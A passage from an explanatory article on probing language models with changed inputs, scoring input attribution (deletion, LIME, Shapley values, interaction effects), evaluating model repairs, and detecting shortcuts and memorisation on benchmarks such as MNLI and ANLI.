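# Probing language models by changing their inputs and repairing them from saved failures

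## What does it mean to probe a model with changed inputs and repair it from saved failures?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word. Developers who want to know why a model gets a question wrong can change the question slightly and see how this affects the answer. They can also save the questions it gets wrong and use them to correct the model. It is harder to tell whether the corrected model has learned something it can use elsewhere or only the right answers to the saved questions.

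In February 2026, a question that many models got wrong spread across social media. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

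### From a wrong answer to a repaired model

The word "walk" on the screen hides how strongly the model favoured it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of each token depends on the text so far and on the model's weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. A developer who can see the probabilities can compare two answers without letting the model write anything. Li and colleagues did this for seven models whose weights anyone can download. They added the cue "Final:" after the question and computed

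$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score means the model gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive". Six of the seven models had positive scores in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, which means "walk" was between about nine and a million times as probable as "drive". The remaining model scored −2.4, giving the correct answer, "drive", the higher probability.

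Next the developer changes the question. Any deliberate change like this is an input perturbation. It is also a counterfactual edit if it alters one meaningful part and leaves a question that a real person might ask. For example, suppose the user is now going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs to take the car, so walking makes sense. A model whose answer depends on the need for the car should switch from "drive" to "walk", while one that uses only the distance will give the same answer as before. When Li and colleagues blanked out or altered the distance, every model shifted towards "drive". Altering the purpose of the trip had smaller effects, in no consistent direction.

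The natural hypothesis is that these models treat the question as one about distance, which has two possible explanations. A model may lack the fact that a car wash needs the car, or it may contain the fact and fail to apply it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that the knowledge is usually there. They gave twelve models 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise behind numbers and procedures, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, on questions chosen because they made a model fail. When the researchers asked about the same common sense without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. This evidence is narrower than the conclusion because it comes from cases where the model had already identified the problem and gone along with the request anyway. Those models were likely to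 have the knowledge, so the result tells us less about models that never mention the car.

"Probing" can also mean looking inside the model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers often train a small separate classifier to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from those activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts these probing classifiers among the most widely used tools for studying the inner workings of models. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) calls them representational probes, and reserves "behavioural probes" for carefully built inputs that reveal something through the model's responses. The gift-card question is a behavioural probe. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, a classifier can find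 information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, so detecting "the car is needed" in the activations would not explain why the model answered "walk". Changing the input can show that the answer depends on a phrase, but not how the model gets from the phrase to the answer.

The developer saves each error after finding it. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure case, which is a single input that the model answers wrongly, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. The car-wash question is a failure case. Asking whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 50 metres away to fill the tank belongs to the same failure mode, because the vehicle again has to be at the destination. Asking which of two car washes is cheaper shares only a topic with the car-wash question. Some evidence suggests that this failure mode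 is real. Li and colleagues tested fourteen models on 142 questions with a hidden requirement. The models averaged 61.5% when the requirement was that some object be present, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of requirement.

The developer uses the saved cases, called the bookmarked set, to make a repair, which is any change meant to correct the failures. The simplest repair adds text to the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried several such additions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with twenty trials each. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%, although the instruction contained no facts about cars. This is consistent with the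 model having the fact but failing to apply it, at least for this one question. Other repairs change the weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, while model editing makes a targeted change meant to alter chosen answers and leave the rest as they were.

The developer then has to test the model again, on more than the saved question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials when the same kind of instruction stood alone. When the instruction was inside a longer prompt of the sort a commercial product uses, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. A repair can also appear to work because it pushes every answer the same way. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions its goal required, the share of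 their 500 questions that it got right every time rose by nine points. But on matched pairs, where a hidden requirement holds in one version and not in the other, the model became if anything slightly worse at telling the versions apart.

If the retest results are disappointing, the developer returns to the hypothesis. *CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined all these steps, from inspecting errors to editing the model, in one interactive system.

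### Benchmarks and unseen questions

A single question about a car wash is a poor measure of common sense, so developers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with agreed answers. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 12,247 everyday questions, each with five possible answers. In one question, the task is to pick where a person would not want a fox. The answer is a hen house, and the wrong choices include England and the mountains. Random guessing scores 20%, the best model of the time scored 55.9%, and people scored 88.9%. Later models have reached human level on benchmarks of this type.

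To answer such an item, a model assigns each candidate a raw score $z_i$, and a function called the softmax turns the five scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}.$$

The model's answer is the candidate with the highest probability. The five probabilities add up to a fixed total, so one candidate's probability can rise simply because another candidate's score fell.

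A model can answer a question correctly without the knowledge the question is meant to test. It may use a shortcut, which is a surface cue that predicts the right answer without that knowledge. When Talmor and colleagues reviewed 100 questions by hand, their best model had correctly answered 77.7% of those whose wording hinted at the answer and 23.8% of those whose answer had to meet several conditions.

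A model can also score well just by memorising, which is why developers keep groups of questions apart. Talmor and colleagues put 80% of their questions in a training set, 10% in a development set (more often called a validation set) and 10% in a test set. Developers use the training items to adjust the model's weights and the validation items to make choices, such as which settings to keep. They use the test items for neither, because a developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that does best on the validation set has fitted that set too, even if the model never trained on it.

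In this benchmark, the best model scored lower when the same concepts appeared in both the training and test questions (55.9%) than when they did not (63.6%), although such overlap usually raises scores. This is probably because the repeated concepts had different correct answers in the test set, so a model that had memorised the old pairings answered incorrectly.

Once a developer saves failures from the validation set and trains the model on them, they become training items. If someone repairs 20 failures from a set of 1,225 questions and nothing else about the model changes, accuracy on that set still rises by 1.6 percentage points. A fair test therefore needs held-out items, which played no part in choosing, making or tuning the repair. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in a model's training data, can also make a test unreliable without anybody intending it.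 The car-wash question is now suspect because it is so well known, and Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated some of their scores.

### Four ways to score a repair

Research on model editing has settled on a few criteria, and *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) defines four of them. Here, $f$ is the model before the repair, $f'$ is the model after it, and $x_e$ is a saved question with intended answer $y_e$.

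Reliability is the share of saved questions for which $f'(x_e) = y_e$. Generality applies the same test to rewordings of those questions. Locality is the share of unrelated questions $x$ for which $f'(x) = f(x)$. Portability is accuracy on questions that the model can answer only by reasoning from the repaired fact. For a repair of the car-wash failure, the test questions might look like this:

| Criterion | Example question | Answer that passes |
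|---|---|---|
| Reliability | I want to wash my car and the car wash is 50 metres away. Walk or drive? | Drive |
| Generality | My car is filthy and there's a car wash just down the street. Do I go on foot or take the car? | Take the car |
| Locality | Where would I not want a fox? | The same answer as before the repair |
| Portability | My sister has my car until six, and the car wash closes at five. Can I get it washed today? | No |

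Locality measures whether the repaired model gives the same answers as the old one, whether or not those answers were correct, so an old mistake that survives the repair counts as a success. The result also depends a good deal on which unrelated questions are chosen. A repair to an answer about cars is unlikely to change an answer about foxes. The gift-card question is a much harder test, because a repair that only made "drive" more probable would change the model's answer to it. Portability questions are informative only if the model got them wrong before the repair.

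The names vary from paper to paper. *OneEdit* (2024) notes that some works call locality "specificity". *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) groups reliability and generality as "edit success", and adds a check on fluency because some edited models repeat themselves or produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. Portability also has several versions. In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), an edit changes who the US President is, and the model should then also give the new President's party. Other portability questions reverse the fact, by naming the person and asking for the office, or refer to the same subject by another name.

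### What a successful repair may have changed

Suppose a developer repairs twenty failures about things that have to be at the destination, and the model now answers all twenty as intended. Its reliability is 100%, but quite different changes in the model could have produced that score.

The repair may have changed little beyond those twenty answers. If so, the model still fails on rewordings about as often as before, and its score on held-out items changes only by chance.

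The repair may instead have corrected each of the twenty facts however the question is worded, in which case generality rises along with reliability. But if the petrol station was not among the twenty, the model still recommends walking there. Portability may or may not rise, since a model can answer every rewording correctly and still fail to draw the consequence about the sister and the closing time. A gain in portability is the earliest sign that the model can use the repaired fact to answer other questions.

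The largest change would be a wider ability to account for what has to be at the destination, whatever the object or place. Scores would then rise on held-out questions about objects and places that are not in the bookmarked set, and preferably on a second benchmark that other people wrote. The model would also have to keep recommending a walk to buy the gift card. Otherwise, we couldn't distinguish a model that had learned to consider the car from one that had only learned to prefer driving.

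A system can improve on its saved failures while barely improving on anything else. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, which studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The agents drew lessons from their failed attempts and stored them outside the model, whose weights stayed fixed, so the result does not directly apply to fine-tuning or model editing. With these lessons, the agents could complete some of the tasks they had failed, but they rarely got better at new ones. Part of the problem was that some lessons were wrong, so the researchers checked them by hand and kept only the correct ones. Success on the old tasks then improved modestly in all five set-ups, but in four of them, final scores on new tasks were no higher than with no lessons. The researchers found that even the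 correct lessons were tied to the particular steps and conditions of the task they came from.

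## How does changing one input show what a model depends on?

Before comparing a model's answers to a question and a changed copy, a developer has to work out how a model with the intended knowledge would respond to the change. Some changes should leave the answer the same, and others should change it. A few remove information needed to answer the question, which should make the model less sure.

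### Seven ways to change a question

Suppose the original question is: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?"

The simplest change is to delete a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. If the sentence about distance is deleted, the correct answer is still "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash, however near it is. Deleting the sentence about washing the car leaves the question without a definite answer, so the probability of "drive" should fall.

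Masking hides a word, usually behind a special placeholder token, without moving the other words, so a changed answer can't come from a shift in their positions. It should have the same effect as deleting the word, unless the rest of the text reveals what was hidden. In "I want to wash my ___", the later words "car wash" nearly reveal the missing word, so masking "car" might not change the answer even if the model depends on the car. Masking and deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, which may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

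Replacing an entity produces a new question with its own definite answer. Changing "car" to "van" should leave the answer as "drive", but changing it to "bicycle" should make the answer "walk", because the owner can wheel a bicycle 50 metres.

A paraphrase says the same thing in other words, so the model's answer should stay the same. Someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed, since rewording can easily drop a condition.

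Negation needs more care because its effect depends on what "not" applies to. In the CommonsenseQA question about where a person would not want a fox, removing "not" should mean that "hen house" is no longer the top answer. Adding the irrelevant statement that the car is not new should leave the answer unchanged. A model that reacts to the word "not" regardless of what it negates will get one of these wrong.

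Reordering the input should also leave the model's answer unchanged if the order carries no meaning. The sentence about distance can come before the sentence about washing the car. But "I'll drive home and then wash the car" puts the car in a different place from "I'll wash the car and then drive home".

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the developer can change the answer choices as well. Moving "hen house" from option A to option D should move the model's letter and leave its answer alone. Swapping one wrong choice for another should have no effect on the answer either, but taking out "hen house" must force a different one. Probabilities are harder to read here. Under the softmax, the ratio between two candidates is

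$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j},$$

which contains no other candidate's score. A new wrong choice can therefore lower the probability of "hen house" without changing how it compares with "England". If the ratio between those two does change, their raw scores have changed, and the model's preference between them depends partly on the other options in the prompt.

### Why one kind of edit is not enough

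A model that always answers "drive" passes every paraphrase test, while one that switches its answer at the slightest change passes the bicycle test. Catching both models requires edits that keep the meaning, which should leave the answer unchanged, as well as edits that change the meaning, which should lead to the new right answer.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used such a pair to look for memorised answers. They started with school mathematics problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning. The model might have worked out the answers internally, or it might have seen the problems in training. For each problem, they made one version with a single number changed, which made the old answer wrong, and another with the text reworded and reordered, which left the answer the same.

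Without written reasoning, the largest of the three main models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 81% of the reworded English problems in at least one of ten attempts, but it still gave the old answer for 32% of the problems with a changed number. When the model could write out its reasoning, these figures improved to 99% and 20%.

This model would have looked sound if tested only on paraphrases. The results with changed numbers suggest that it remembered some of the answers, though 32% is an upper bound because about a tenth of the number edits did not change the answer, and repeating the old answer once in ten attempts was probably enough to count. The measure also checks only whether the old answer has gone, so a model that replaced it with a wrong number would score as well as one that solved the new problem.

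### Turning changed answers into scores

A real prompt has many parts, and a developer may not know which to suspect. Attribution methods change all of them systematically and give each part an attribution score, a number saying how much it contributed to a given output. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the right answer on the full input $x$, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the input without segment $i$, where a segment can be a word, a phrase or a sentence. The deletion score is

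$$D_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

For $n$ segments this takes $n+1$ model calls, one for the original and one for each deletion.

In an invented example where this method goes wrong, the prompt always contains the distance and the choice between walking and driving. Segment A is "I want to wash my car", and segment B is "My car is in the garage at home".

| Segments in the prompt | Probability of "drive" |
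|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.70 |

Deleting A lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, so A's deletion score is 0.40. Deleting B lowers it to 0.40, so B's score is 0.30. The scores add up to 0.70, but the two segments together raised the probability by only 0.50. The total is too high because the segments interact. A adds 0.20 on its own and 0.40 when B is present, and deletion credits the extra 0.20 to both segments. Redundant segments can instead score too low. If a prompt mentions twice that the car needs washing, deleting either mention may change nothing, and both would score zero.

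LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced in 2016, removes segments in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. Each changed input becomes a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with $z_i = 1$ if segment $i$ is present. LIME then looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big[f(z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i\Big]^2,$$

usually with a penalty for using too many segments. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to inputs close to the original, which makes the fit local. The weight $w_i$ is the score of segment $i$.

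The scores depend on the choice of $\pi$. If all four inputs in the example count equally, the scores are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. If an input's influence halves with each missing segment, they become 0.33 and 0.23. If the input with neither segment has no influence, they are 0.40 and 0.30, which match the scores from deletion. A straight-line fit cannot represent the interaction between A and B, so the weighting determines how much of it each score includes.

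The Shapley value handles the interaction by a fixed rule. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to text, it averages what a segment adds over every order in which the segments could enter the prompt:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

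Here $N$ is the set of all segments, and $S$ runs over the groups that leave out segment $i$. Two segments, A and B, can be added in two orders. If A is added first, it contributes 0.20 and B then contributes 0.30. If B is added first, it contributes 0.10 and A then contributes 0.40. The averages are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, which sum to the total gain of 0.50.

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
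| Deletion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| LIME, influence halving with each missing segment | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they don't show whether A and B interact. They divide the extra 0.20 equally between A and B. They would have been the same if the probabilities had been 0.50 with A only and 0.40 with B only, with no interaction. A developer who wants to know whether the model combines the two facts has to look at the four probabilities.

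Computing an exact Shapley value also requires the model's output for every combination of segments. For $n$ segments, that is $2^n$ inputs, so two segments require four and fifteen require 32,768. SHAP, a family of methods from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), estimates the values from fewer inputs.

### LLM Analyzer

Deleting single words creates many combinations, and much of the resulting text is ungrammatical. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with LLM Analyzer, an interactive tool that removes or replaces grammatical units.

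The tool first runs a parser, a program that works out which word each word depends on. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", the word "neck" depends on "in", and neither makes sense without the other, so the tool joins them into "in the neck". It treats an adjective such as "intense" as removable. This divides the sentence into seven components, including a marker for the "and". The tool then uses three rules to determine which combinations make a sentence. If it removes a component, it also removes everything that depends on that component. If it keeps a component, it also keeps the parts that component needs. If it keeps an "and", it must keep at least one of the things the "and" joins.

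The user chooses how finely to split the text. For example, "Intense pain in the neck" can be three segments or one, and "in the stomach" can replace "in the neck". The tool also uses a language model to generate two lists of replacements, one that keeps the meaning and one that changes it.

To score free-text responses, the user writes a test that each response passes or fails, such as whether it contains a certain drug's name. The tool runs the model five times on each changed input and records the share of responses that pass. One sentence typically yields about 46 changed versions, which require about 230 model calls. Five responses give only a rough estimate of a version's pass rate (the standard error is about 0.22 if the true rate is one half), so a surprising result for one version may be due to chance.

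The tool computes its scores with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted straight-line fit like LIME's. For $M$ segments, an input that keeps $|z|$ of them has the weight

$$\omega(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

With four segments, an input that keeps one or three of them has weight 0.25, and an input that keeps two has weight 0.125. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full input, so in practice the fit must match those two exactly, which makes the scores add up to the total gain. In LLM Analyzer, however, the grammar rules exclude many combinations. The fit uses only the remaining ones, so its scores may not equal the Shapley values over all combinations.

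Cheng and colleagues checked the grammar of shortened versions of 5,000 sentences, 1,000 from each of five collections covering medicine, law, finance, education and news. Making the versions took about 0.7 seconds per sentence on a laptop. An automatic checker found no new errors in 97.2% of them on average, from 95.9% for finance to 98.3% for medicine. The researchers regard 97.2% as a lower bound, but a checker can also miss errors. One of their published samples reads "You're losing money in than one way." A shortened version can also be grammatical but something nobody would write, such as "For all kinds, we are."

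In a demonstration of the tool, an imaginary trainee doctor tests GPT-3.5, which has correctly chosen the drug nitrofurantoin for a woman with a urinary infection who is 22 weeks pregnant. The trainee groups changed versions of the input by whether they mention "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation". When both phrases are present, the model usually chooses the right drug, but in 20 versions it does so less than half the time. She then changes the pregnancy to 38 weeks, when the drug is no longer suitable. The model now recommends it less often, so the answer depends on the stage of pregnancy. Some versions still produce the recommendation more than half the time, and those failures would be worth saving.

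In the user study, eight people, most of them familiar with explanation methods, had 20 minutes to explain how GPT-3.5 answered a question about a Canadian actor, and all of them finished. On a five-point scale, they rated the tool 4.62 for exploring what would happen if the text changed and 4.38 for finding a change that would alter the answer. They gave it 3.75 for explaining why the model answered as it did and 3.62 for finding what could change without altering the answer. Two participants had trouble interpreting the SHAP values. Nearly all filtered for versions with a different answer and sorted them by length to find the smallest change responsible. One participant found that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments made the model answer wrongly.

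Six researchers who tried the tool in separate interviews were also positive, and one said that attributions alone don't give users enough to make decisions. These are a small group's opinions about usefulness. The study didn't test whether people with the tool understand a model better, or make better repairs, than people without it.

### Models that return only text

Many commercial models return answers without probabilities. A developer can still delete sentences from the input and see how the answer changes, but has to repeat each call to average out the randomness. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) moved most of that work to a training stage.

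They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a small network on them as a stand-in. It gives each pair an "energy" $E(x, y)$, which is low when the response $y$ fits the prompt $x$. The training sets real pairs against mismatched ones, and also against responses by people or other models. The deletion score for prompt sentence $i$ is then

$$\Delta E_i = E(x_{\setminus i}, y) - E(x, y),$$

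and a positive value means that the sentence helped the response fit. The researchers used this score to check the stand-in, and then used the stand-in to train a second network that picks out the important sentences in one pass.

For a prompt of about 15 sentences, the paper's version of LIME needed 1,000 calls to the target model, the limit set for it. The new method needs 20,000 calls for training and none afterwards, so it uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts of this length. It suits a company that audits thousands of answers to similar prompts, but not a developer investigating one failure, because the stand-in works only for the model and the kind of task it was trained on.

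It is also less accurate. To test a set of chosen sentences, Rezaee and colleagues gave the model only those sentences, then everything except those sentences, and measured how much better the first output matched the original. With Llama 3.1 8B writing short biographies from listed facts, their method scored 0.108 on logical entailment, compared with 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for random choices. On sentence similarity, their method scored 0.023 and LIME scored 0.301. LIME also led on the third measure, which used the model's token probabilities. The researchers attribute LIME's lead on these last two measures to overlap in wording. The network's scores are learned estimates of the model's behavior, so a developer would be wise to confirm an important score by deleting the sentence and calling the model itself.

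### Scores from conditional probabilities

When the model's token probabilities are available, there is an alternative to deleting a word or covering it with a placeholder. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat the word as unknown. If $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the response and $p_{-i}$ the prompt with token $i$ unknown, the score is

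$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-i})}.$$

A score of 0.69 means that knowing the token doubles the probability of the response. To calculate the denominator, the method tries every token $t$ in the vocabulary $V$ at that position and weights each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt:

$$P(r \mid p_{-i}) = \sum_{t \in V} P(r \mid p_{i \to t})\, P(t \mid p_{-i}),$$

where $p_{i \to t}$ is the prompt with $t$ at position $i$. A model predicts only forwards, so it can't supply the last factor directly. Bayes' rule recovers it from two things the model does compute: the probability of $t$ after the earlier tokens, and the probability of the later tokens once $t$ is in place. Nonsensical substitutes have little influence, because the model gives them a low probability.

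A token can score near zero because it has no bearing on the response, or because the rest of the prompt makes it so predictable that knowing it adds nothing, as with "car" in the car-wash question. Shilpika and colleagues distinguish these cases by measuring how many different tokens could plausibly fill the position. In the newer models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from their surroundings.

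A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more probable. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a text labeled "Passage" about a space probe and asked about the launch date. The response was muddled, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. The model preferred a token that would turn the label into something like "Sentence". When the researchers made that change, the model answered clearly, even though the label contained no information about the probe.

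The method requires one pass through the model for every vocabulary token at every prompt position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 30, that is 1.5 million passes for one response. Trying only the most likely tokens would take fewer passes, but the researchers leave that to future work. They compared their method with five other attribution methods, and it was the best or close to the best in most cases. The comparison covered seven prompts and six models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on models of the size people use today.

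### Interactions between words

All these methods give each part of the input a score of its own. But some of what matters belongs to a combination, like the extra 0.20 that A and B produced together. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, calculate an effect for every group of words $S$:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S').$$

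Here $v(S')$ is the model's output when only the words in $S'$ are visible and placeholders replace the rest. For the two-segment example, this gives $0.70 - 0.40 - 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.20$. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the right answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the output, and on that scale the same interaction is about 0.71. They also calculate a related effect for groups of words in which any one is enough, such as "terrible" and "awful" in a bad review.

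One test question was which animal does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template made the model switch from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, so the model still connected the two words much as before. But the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination no longer favoured the right answer.

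The researchers then measured how far such effects change across five templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each group of words with a sizeable effect, they divided the change by the average size of the two effects:

$$\frac{|I_S - \hat{I}_S|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|I_S| + |\hat{I}_S|\big)},$$

where $\hat{I}_S$ is the effect under the other template, after rescaling. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2, the maximum, if the effect reverses its sign. Across 50 models the averages ran from 1.27 to 1.75. When a new template changed the answer, about half of the sizeable effects reversed, and when the answer stayed the same, most of them were still unstable. An unchanged answer after a paraphrase is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have reached it by a different combination of words.

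Models tuned to follow instructions were more stable than their untuned versions, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Models that use all their parameters for every token did better than "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped, and the first example usually helped most. The improvement was mainly in effects that involve few words, and was smallest in those that involve many, which were the least stable to begin with.

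Part of that pattern may come from the arithmetic. A two-word effect combines four model outputs and a ten-word effect combines 1,024, so small fluctuations can accumulate. The effects add up to the model's output by definition, whatever the model is doing inside, so their sum doesn't show that they describe something real. Better evidence is that Qin and colleagues could closely reproduce the outputs from the largest 3% to 5% of the effects.

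The full calculation needs $2^n$ masked inputs for $n$ words. The egg question and its four choices contain 13 words, which makes 8,192 inputs for each template and 40,960 for all five. To reduce the number of inputs for longer prompts, the researchers hold uninformative words fixed and merge related words into phrases. They must therefore decide how to group words, as LLM Analyzer's users do, and their choice affects the results because the calculation no longer measures interactions between words in the same phrase.

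## When does a changed input give a misleading answer?

A changed input is informative only if the model's answer changes, or stays the same, for the reason the developer has in mind. The model may keep its answer because the question still contains a cue the developer overlooked. It may also change its answer because the edit garbled the text or made the question harder.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took benchmark questions, removed words that a human reader would need, and counted how often models still answered correctly. They tested eight large language models and some encoders, which are older, smaller models that researchers fine-tune separately for each task.

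### Benchmark questions without nouns

The main task was natural language inference, in which the model receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they are related. For example, the premise "Maria drove her car to the car wash" entails "Maria's car was at the car wash", is neutral about "The car was dirty", and contradicts "Maria walked to the car wash". Removing the nouns reduces the premise to "drove her to the" and the last hypothesis to "walked to the".

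MNLI is a benchmark of such pairs. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses, and they often used words like "not" and "never" to write contradictions. A simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 54.3% right, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. ANLI is a harder benchmark with three rounds of questions. Its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer such cues. The same sort of classifier scores only 42% to 43% on it.

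Models start from different scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of its performance above chance each one kept:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{perturbed score} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean score} - \text{chance}}.$$

The encoder RoBERTa scored 87.8% on the original MNLI questions and 72.8% when the nouns were removed. These scores are 54.5 and 39.5 points above chance, so its retained performance, R, is 39.5 divided by 54.5, or 72%. A model that fell to chance would have an R of zero.

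| System | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a larger version for ANLI) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The same edit can therefore make a model look robust on one benchmark and fragile on another. Size made little difference on MNLI. Of the two OLMo models, which had the same training data, the one with more than four times as many parameters kept only two percentage points more.

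Grok 4.7 is the exception, since it kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis caution against concluding that reasoning removes the difference between the benchmarks. This is a single model, and it doesn't return the answer scores they needed to correct for bias. They also tested it on only 400 questions per task, so sampling error alone is about six points on the MNLI figure.

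### Damaged text pushes models towards one answer

This bias is a preference for one label regardless of the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the original MNLI questions, and to 87% after the nouns were removed. A model that gives nearly every question the same label scores close to chance, even if it still gives a label a higher probability when that label is correct.

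Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by centring the scores. Let $s_{i,a}$ be the model's score for label $a$ on question $i$. For each kind of edit, they subtracted the label's average score over all $n$ questions:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,a} = s_{i,a} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{j,a}.$$

The model's answer is then the label with the highest centred score. Suppose "neutral" scores 3 points higher than "contradiction" on average, but only 1 point higher on a particular question. The raw answer is "neutral", but the centred answer is "contradiction", because this question favours "contradiction" more than the average question does.

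By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to keep 22% of its MNLI performance without nouns. After centring, which subtracts the average score across questions with the same edit, the figure is 49%. Centring doesn't use the right answers, but it needs scores for many questions, because the average for a single question is that question's own score and subtracting it leaves zero. Centring is also impossible for models that return only text, such as Mistral Large 3, so the 36% that this model kept on MNLI may be too low.

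Removing words from an input can lower a model's accuracy partly because the resulting text is unfamiliar. RoBERTa scored 77.7% on questions without nouns after fine-tuning on MNLI examples without nouns, compared with 72.8% after normal training. About a third of the normally trained model's 15-point loss therefore didn't depend on information that only the nouns could supply. In contrast, the OLMo large language models gained no more from five nounless examples in the prompt than from five ordinary ones.

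Odd inputs can raise a score. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two versions of Anthropic's small model Haiku that became more accurate on one benchmark as the number of typos increased. Small models from four other families did not. Haiku's outputs also became shorter, so the gain did not come from writing longer answers. A developer who saw only the Haiku result could easily misexplain it.

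### Memorisation or shortcuts?

A model might answer MNLI questions with the nouns removed because it saw the original questions in training and still recognises them, or because the remaining words contain a shortcut. If it recognises the questions, it should do better on those whose text was in its training data. If it uses a shortcut, it should do better on questions whose hypothesis reveals the label, and it should lose that advantage when an edit removes the revealing words.

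Talman and Chatzikyriakidis began with three indicators of contamination. They hid one word in each question and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. In the tasks with paired sentences, it restored 43% to 70% of the words, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the question, it restored 23% to 35%, and the rate was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.

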